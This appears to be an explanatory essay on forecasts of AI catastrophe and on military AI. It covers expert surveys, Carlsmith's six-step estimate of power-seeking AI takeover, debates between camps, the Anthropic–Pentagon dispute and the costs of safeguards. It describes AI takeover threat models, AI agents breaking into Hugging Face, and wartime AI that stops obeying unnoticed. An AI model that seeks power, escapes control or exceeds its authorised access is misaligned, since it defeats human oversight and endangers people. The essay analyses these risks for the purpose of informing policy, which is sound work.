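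The median of 5 per cent is better evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously than that the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* doubt that respondents analysed the question carefully. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

The results look very different when researchers can name any worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey, with 4,260 usable responses, that asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. About 3 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use. One respondent dismissed a "SkyNet-like scenario" and worried instead about what criminals, armed forces and corporations would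 do with much less intelligent AI.

These two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can put a 5 per cent chance on extinction and still worry more about something that seems almost certain, such as fraud. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

A tournament held from June to October 2022 tested whether forecasting skill made a difference. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. They debated and then estimated the risks up to 2100. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the medians for AI:

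| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. People who already fear AI may be more likely to study it for a living, which would raise the experts' figures. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats the link between short-term and longer-term accuracy as an open question, which forecasts for 2030 should help answer.

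More discussion doesn't seem to close the gap. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

### What has moved since

Expectations of what AI can do have changed much more than estimates of catastrophe. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, as Live Science reported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters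 Update Their AI Timelines* found that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026.

The panel's newest forecasts of AI catastrophe date from May and June 2026. A catastrophe again means that more than 10 per cent of people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the chance of this under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

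| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the rapid-progress figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12 per cent that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups contained different people and the 2022 question didn't specify a rate of progress. AI Impacts repeats its questions, so its surveys would be better for tracking a trend, but the results of its 2024 survey were still "coming soon" when it published AI Impacts' *FAQ*|FAQ about its methods in October 2025.

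The panel considered a much smaller disaster more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Members of the public gave 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The threshold is low enough that the Minab school strike might have met it if investigators had shown that AI caused the strike.

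One forecast is relevant to a seizure of power. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Elected leaders can also dismantle a democracy without a coup, so the forecast isn't the probability of a coup by robot police.

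Some people inside AI companies give much higher figures than the panel. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He was responding to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* adds that Hubinger rated the risk from current models as low and was worried about self-improving AI leading to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

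The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the companies' messaging might be marketing ahead of their stock market listings. That is a reasonable suspicion about company statements, but it doesn't easily explain why an employee would resign and publicly call his employer reckless. Hubinger and Coxon also know about unreleased work that outside forecasters can't see. But they work among people who share their fears, and knowing how fast a model is improving doesn't help them predict how governments would respond to a disaster.

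### Carlsmith's six steps

Most of these estimates come without an explanation of how they were reached. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith explained his in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021. He divided the path to an AI takeover into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The table also shows how the final result changes if one estimate moves by ten percentage points and the others stay the same.

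| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or strategy | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
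| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Multiplying the six estimates gives the overall probability:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent.

Several small changes to the estimates in the table can together make a dramatic difference to the result, though no single change does. If each of the first five estimates falls by ten percentage points, the result is 1.8 per cent. If each rises by ten points, it is 12 per cent. Two people could therefore disagree mildly at every step and reach results more than six times apart.

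In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. A reader in late 2026 might also raise the original estimate by treating the first two steps as settled, given how capable AI agents have become and how much companies and armed forces want them. Setting the probabilities of both steps to 100 per cent and leaving the others unchanged gives 9.9 per cent.

Critics often say that a long chain of probabilities makes a danger look smaller than it is. Multiplying six probabilities below one always gives a result smaller than any of them, and the chain covers only one route to disaster. If there were three independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the overall chance would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that one formula for all AI risk would obscure the differences between misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, failures within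 organisations and competition. Carlsmith's calculation also leaves out accidental escalation and seizures of power, because neither requires AI to seek power.

People can also forget that their estimate for each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. By the fifth step, developers have already failed to build safe systems, and those systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, so someone who pictures today's world will probably estimate too low. But a chain of steps can also raise estimates, because a detailed story feels more plausible than it should and people are reluctant to write down 1 per cent for a step they have just read a chapter about.

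The other complaint is that the inputs are guesses. There are no past cases of humanity losing power to machines against which to check the 40 per cent. When Carlsmith's reviewers gave their own probabilities for the same six steps, Nate Soares's overall estimate was more than three-quarters, while the sceptical Thorstad's was far less than a thousandth of one per cent. The method is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding who is right.

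### What the main camps believe

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think disaster is the default outcome. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so can't choose what goals the systems end up with. They think a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would have no use for people and could defeat them. Developers would have to get it right the first time, because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. They therefore want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that this would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate.

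Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, consider a catastrophe a serious possibility that people can still prevent. Bengio put the chance at 20 per cent in 2023, and he now works on AI that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Hinton usually says 10 to 20 per cent, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50 per cent. He has said that his own view is above 50 per cent, but he gives a lower figure because colleagues he respects are less worried. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he says anyone who offers such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

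The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They distinguish what an AI system can do in a laboratory from the power people and institutions give it, and they expect that power to grow slowly enough for ordinary safeguards to keep up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

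Military scholars worry more about how people will use unreliable machines. Besides a "flash war", Scharre fears that competition will push armed forces to field systems before testing them properly. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, stresses that armies often adopt new technology slowly and that commanders have good reasons to avoid weapons they can't trust. In 2021 the two proposed practical agreements between rivals, such as rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles, modelled on Cold War rules for ships at sea. Neither seems to have published a probability of catastrophe, and the dangers they describe don't require superintelligence.

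Much of the disagreement is about **future capability**. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is almost certain if superintelligence arrives, while Scharre describes dangers that exist with the drones and software of 2026. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, found two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only about a fifth of the respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about survival and resources. Some sceptics may therefore doubt the risk without having encountered this argument. But people who find the argument convincing are more likely to keep studying it, so familiarity with it doesn't show that it is correct.

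Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends most on how quickly organizations adopt AI. It works well for hospitals and courts, where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators are cautious. It seems weaker for armed forces in a war or an arms race, since Ukraine and the Pentagon have adopted AI quickly. Still, armed forces can buy AI quickly without giving it command.

The camps also disagree about **whether people will heed warnings**. Optimists quoted in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) point to earlier threats, such as the Y2K computer bug, that did little harm because people fixed them in time. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from weak systems may not apply to one that can outwit its makers.

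The record so far supports both sides. OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it then changed its monitoring. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called on the US government to support efforts to control the pace of AI development. The panel's median expert puts the chance at 50% that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union will block or limit an AI system's first public release on safety grounds.

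### Smaller wars and a missing number

The forecasts above rarely distinguish between kinds of war, and most research on AI and war considers only conflict between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines whether civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could matter almost as much. The world had 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

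To study how a small war might become a large one, they use a chain much like Carlsmith's:

rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that leaders manage to calm down)

AI could raise the second and third terms, for example by shortening the time leaders have to decide, and could reduce de-escalation if fake videos make rivals distrust each other's messages. No proxy war between the United States and the Soviet Union became a direct war, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to leaders managing a high risk, sometimes barely. They think more small wars would probably make a great-power war more likely as AI improves. These judgements concern the direction of the effect, not its size.

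They also think smaller wars would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, because fighters learn skills in war zones that they can't get from a chatbot. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. But so far, the skills that have spread are human ones, such as flying drones, and do not involve advanced AI.

Kempkey and colleagues describe three ways a smaller war could raise the risk of losing control of AI. A government that is losing might deploy an AI system before testing it properly. A state whose officials have fled or died might let AI take over intelligence and administration, which would give a misaligned system more information and power. In the confusion of a war with many different AI systems, people might not notice that one had stopped obeying, or might be unable to tell whose it was.

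Each of these could also turn out differently. Commanders may prefer a predictable weapon to a more capable one, AI may assist officials without replacing them, and better monitoring could make failures easier to see. All three depend on smaller states or armed groups obtaining AI advanced enough to escape control, and Kempkey and colleagues don't predict when that might happen.

Kempkey and colleagues put no number on the chance of loss of control because they think even a rough calculation would produce "false precision". They consider the links between smaller wars and loss of control still too speculative to estimate, and call for more research on them first. Carlsmith was willing to guess at each step because an explicit guess gives critics something to correct.

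## Do the benefits of military AI outweigh the danger?

The benefits probably outweigh the danger for some uses. A gun that shoots down missiles before they hit a ship protects the crew and is unlikely to start a war. For AI that advises on strikes against a nuclear-armed rival, the answer depends on the small probability that its advice leads to war, which nobody knows how to measure.

### What armed forces gain

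The best figures from Ukraine are about jamming. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated that 60–80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. CSIS reported at about the same time that automatic final guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of about seven. Nobody has published a comparison that used similar targets, weather and pilots, so the real gain may be smaller. Armies can also avoid radio jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These keep the pilot in control until impact, although the cable is heavy, can snag and limits the range.

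Automatic defences have a simpler justification, which is that people can be too slow. If 30 missiles arrive together and the crew has a minute to respond, an officer who must approve each shot gets two seconds per missile. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx gun, but the crew had left it on standby. The gun might have missed anyway, but keeping a machine from firing can also lead to deaths, as letting the Patriot fire did in 2003.

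Defending against a large attack doesn't always require such speed. When Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, Israel said it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of them. The drones took hours to arrive, so people had time to decide how to respond to that part of the attack.

Machines can also replace soldiers in combat. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position and its surviving defenders using only drones and ground robots. People steered those machines remotely, so the operation is better evidence for remote control than for AI. But leaders may be more willing to fight if their own troops are safe. The United States carried out about 400 drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 onwards, a campaign it could hardly have sustained with ground troops.

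Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that an American unit using Maven could match the busiest targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. Her comparison covers output but not accuracy. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) repeats the Pentagon's claim that its chatbots are "cutting many tasks from months to days", which is hard to judge without a list of the tasks. A less impressed American official, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), describes using a commercial chatbot at home to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems.

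The most ambitious claim is that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued this since the 2000s. He argues that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until the target is identified. It won't panic or take revenge, and it could record war crimes by the troops beside it. Arkin pointed to a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about a tenth of the troops admitted mistreating civilians. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

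Arkin asks that robots do better than soldiers, not that they be perfect, and he has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they do. There are no reliable field data on whether any robot meets that standard. His argument is strongest for situations like a checkpoint, where a soldier may fire out of fear. It doesn't help with errors like the strike on the school at Minab, where a robot with the same outdated record would have attacked the same building. A robot that obeyed every order would also carry out a commander's cruel ones.

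### The argument from rivalry

Many supporters of military AI would accept some of these doubts and still want to move fast, because a state that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. An army that approves a strike in one minute, when its enemy needs ten, can hit a mobile rocket launcher before it drives away. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wants "absolute decision superiority", according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. President Trump has asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the United States stays ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

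This argument is strong for Ukraine, which could lose territory while waiting for a better-tested drone. It is weaker for a country at peace, whose leaders may also be wrong about who is ahead. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the United States.

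The usual reply is that competition pushes states into using systems they haven't tested. Suppose Upland and Lowland, the two countries with the drones on the river, have each built an AI to direct their forces. Each country can field its AI now or test it for two more years. If only one country fields its AI now, it gains 4 points and its rival loses 4. If both do, these gains and losses cancel out. Each untested system in the field also adds a risk of accidental war, which lowers each country's expected score by 3 points. The table gives Upland's score first.

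| | Lowland tests first | Lowland fields it now |
|---|---|---|
| Upland tests first | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| Upland fields it now | 1, −7 | −6, −6 |

Whatever Lowland does, Upland scores one point more by fielding its system now, and the same is true for Lowland. Both therefore skip the tests and score −6 each, although each would have scored 0 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

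The dilemma disappears if accidents are harmful enough. If the expected loss per untested system were 5 points instead of 3, each country would do better to test first even if its rival didn't, and they wouldn't need a treaty. If the true loss is 5 but both governments believe it is 3, they will mistakenly field their systems untested, skipping the tests that might have corrected that belief.

Real governments also choose more than once, so Upland might hold back this year if it could see that Lowland was doing the same. But testing programmes are much harder to observe by satellite than missile silos are. The 4 points may also not be real, since a system that fails in its first battle gives its owner no advantage. Commanders know this, which is one reason to expect more caution than the table suggests.

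### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, fell out over how to weigh these risks. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the armed forces, according to documents released after a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude's use and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

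Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. He thought fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he considered current AI too unreliable to run them and said proper safeguards didn't exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve the technology.

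He objected to surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would weaken the case for the first restriction but strengthen the case for restricting surveillance.

The Pentagon argued that the law already sets limits and that a supplier shouldn't add its own. At a meeting in February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no company could have a veto over the department. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. If that is right, it was a serious practical objection, because an officer under missile attack can't wait for a company's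 approval. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

When Anthropic still refused on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply-chain risk" and told military contractors to stop all business with it. Congress had created the label to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, and no American company had received it before. Only days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, and doing so would have meant treating the model as essential.

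Hegseth applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The two restrictions were only terms in a contract, and she found no evidence that Anthropic could see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon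 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work and the work its contractors do for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, Michael said. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*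 that the full court would probably take the case.

Neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon. The Pentagon worried that a model would refuse a legitimate order in battle, while Anthropic worried that one would carry out an attack it should not. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, and there is no public data on how often either would happen.

### What other companies accepted

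OpenAI agreed to let its technology be used for "all lawful purposes" the day after Anthropic refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) still rules out using the technology for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes decisions automatically. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's restrictions, so the companies disagree less about what is dangerous than about how to prevent it.

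OpenAI's contract bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop, so the clause may rule out very little. OpenAI says the contract also locks in the rules as they stood when it signed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that American contract law doesn't support that claim.

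A more concrete limit is that the models run only in data centres, with OpenAI's own safety software and cleared staff involved. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use the models. But while the link works, a model could in principle choose the drone's targets, so the safety software matters a lot. The Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

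On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks (Noury 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). At least one of these agreements calls for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, a person familiar with it told reporters. OpenAI has since said that it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*). Such a law would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by switching to a more accommodating company.

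### How small would the risk have to be?

Suppose a military AI system saves 1,000 lives a year but could also trigger a war that kills 10 million people. The gain is cancelled if the system adds this much to the yearly chance of such a war:

1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in 50 years is only about 0.5 per cent. The system would probably save 50,000 people over that time without causing a disaster, and its operators would have good reason to call it safe, even though it would do no net good on average.

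Deterrence could change the answer. If the system makes an enemy less likely to attack, it prevents some wars as well as risking others, and the expected number of lives saved each year becomes

1,000 − 10,000,000 × (a − d)

where a is the yearly risk of war that the system adds through errors and d is the yearly risk it removes through deterrence.

| Risk added by errors | Risk removed by deterrence | Expected lives saved per year |
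|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 0 |
| 2 in 10,000 | None | −1,000 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 2,000 |

A supporter and an opponent could agree about the system's errors and still disagree about whether it saves lives, because their estimates of the chance that it will deter a war differ by one or two in 10,000. The system could also make war more likely if the enemy feels threatened enough to strike first, or rushes out a copy with its own errors.

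Nobody can measure such probabilities well. A system that adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of war each year has a 99 per cent chance of causing no war in its first decade. For a system a hundred times safer, the chance is 99.99 per cent. Ten years without a war are therefore almost no evidence of which kind of system is in use, even though the first carries ten times the break-even risk and the second a tenth of it.

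Near misses are more informative because there are more of them. If each accidental war came after 100 near misses on average, the more dangerous system would produce about one near miss every ten years, and the safer system about one every thousand years. A register of failures and near misses, like the one in the Senate's draft law, would therefore help. But the figure of 100 is a guess, and armed forces have reasons to keep such incidents secret.

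The calculation also gives every life equal weight, which governments at war rarely do. A defence minister may count the 1,000 soldiers saved as a success, while many of the 10 million people at risk live in other countries and have no say in the decision.

### What safeguards cost

Governments can add safeguards to a system instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. Suppose a safeguard in the example reduces the lives saved from 1,000 to 800 a year but cuts the risk of war from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The expected loss from war falls from 1,000 lives a year to 500, so the system saves a net 300 lives a year instead of none. A safeguard can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes a weapon less effective, and some of the safeguards below cost very little.

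| Safeguard | Cost in military value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | High against incoming missiles, low for planned strikes | The person may approve everything |
| Limits on area and time | Low for defences, higher for weapons that hunt moving targets | Civilians can enter the area |
| Reliable recall | High where the enemy jams radio | An enemy may forge or block the signal |
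| Separation from nuclear systems | Some duplicate equipment and slower sharing of data | People can still carry a false report across |
| Testing before use | Delay, which matters most in wartime | The enemy may do something the testers didn't try |
| US-China crisis talks | Almost none | Either side may not pick up the phone |

Human approval is easiest to require when the target can't move. A bridge or a barracks will still be there in an hour, so the attacker loses little by checking properly. A sensible rule would depend on the time available and allow automatic fire only at objects, such as missiles, that are unlikely to have people on board.

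**Limits on area and time** suit defensive weapons, which guard one place anyway. A commander could also confine attack drones to searching a few square kilometres of front line for 20 minutes. The enemy may drive out of that area, but the restriction limits the harm if the software misidentifies targets.

**Recall** conflicts most directly with the reason for building autonomous drones, which is to attack without a radio link. Designers could make a drone abort unless it receives a fresh signal every few minutes, but an enemy could then disarm the whole fleet by jamming the signal. Recall is much more practical for planning software in a headquarters, because the software is connected by cable and its operators can cut the power.

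Separating conventional military AI from nuclear systems looks like the best trade-off between safety and military usefulness. Few drone strikes or supply plans need access to nuclear command networks, so separation would give up little in an ordinary battle. The main cost would be a second set of the satellites and radars that conventional and nuclear forces now share.

The cost of **testing** a weapon varies greatly with its price. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. With $500 drones, that costs about $1.5 million if every trial destroys the drone. With Patriot interceptors at roughly $4 million each, it would cost $12 billion, so engineers must rely mostly on simulations and on tests that track targets without firing. Each software update can also make old results unreliable, and Ukrainian developers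 may update a drone within weeks.

**Talks with China** sacrifice almost no military value. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents that leaves both free to build what they like, and their new dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The main risk is giving away secrets. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official now at OpenAI, has advised negotiators to consider what information they can expect in return for what they share.

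For a crisis line to work, both sides also have to answer it during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to speak to him. Routine calls about minor AI faults would at least let each side check, before a crisis, whether the other answers.
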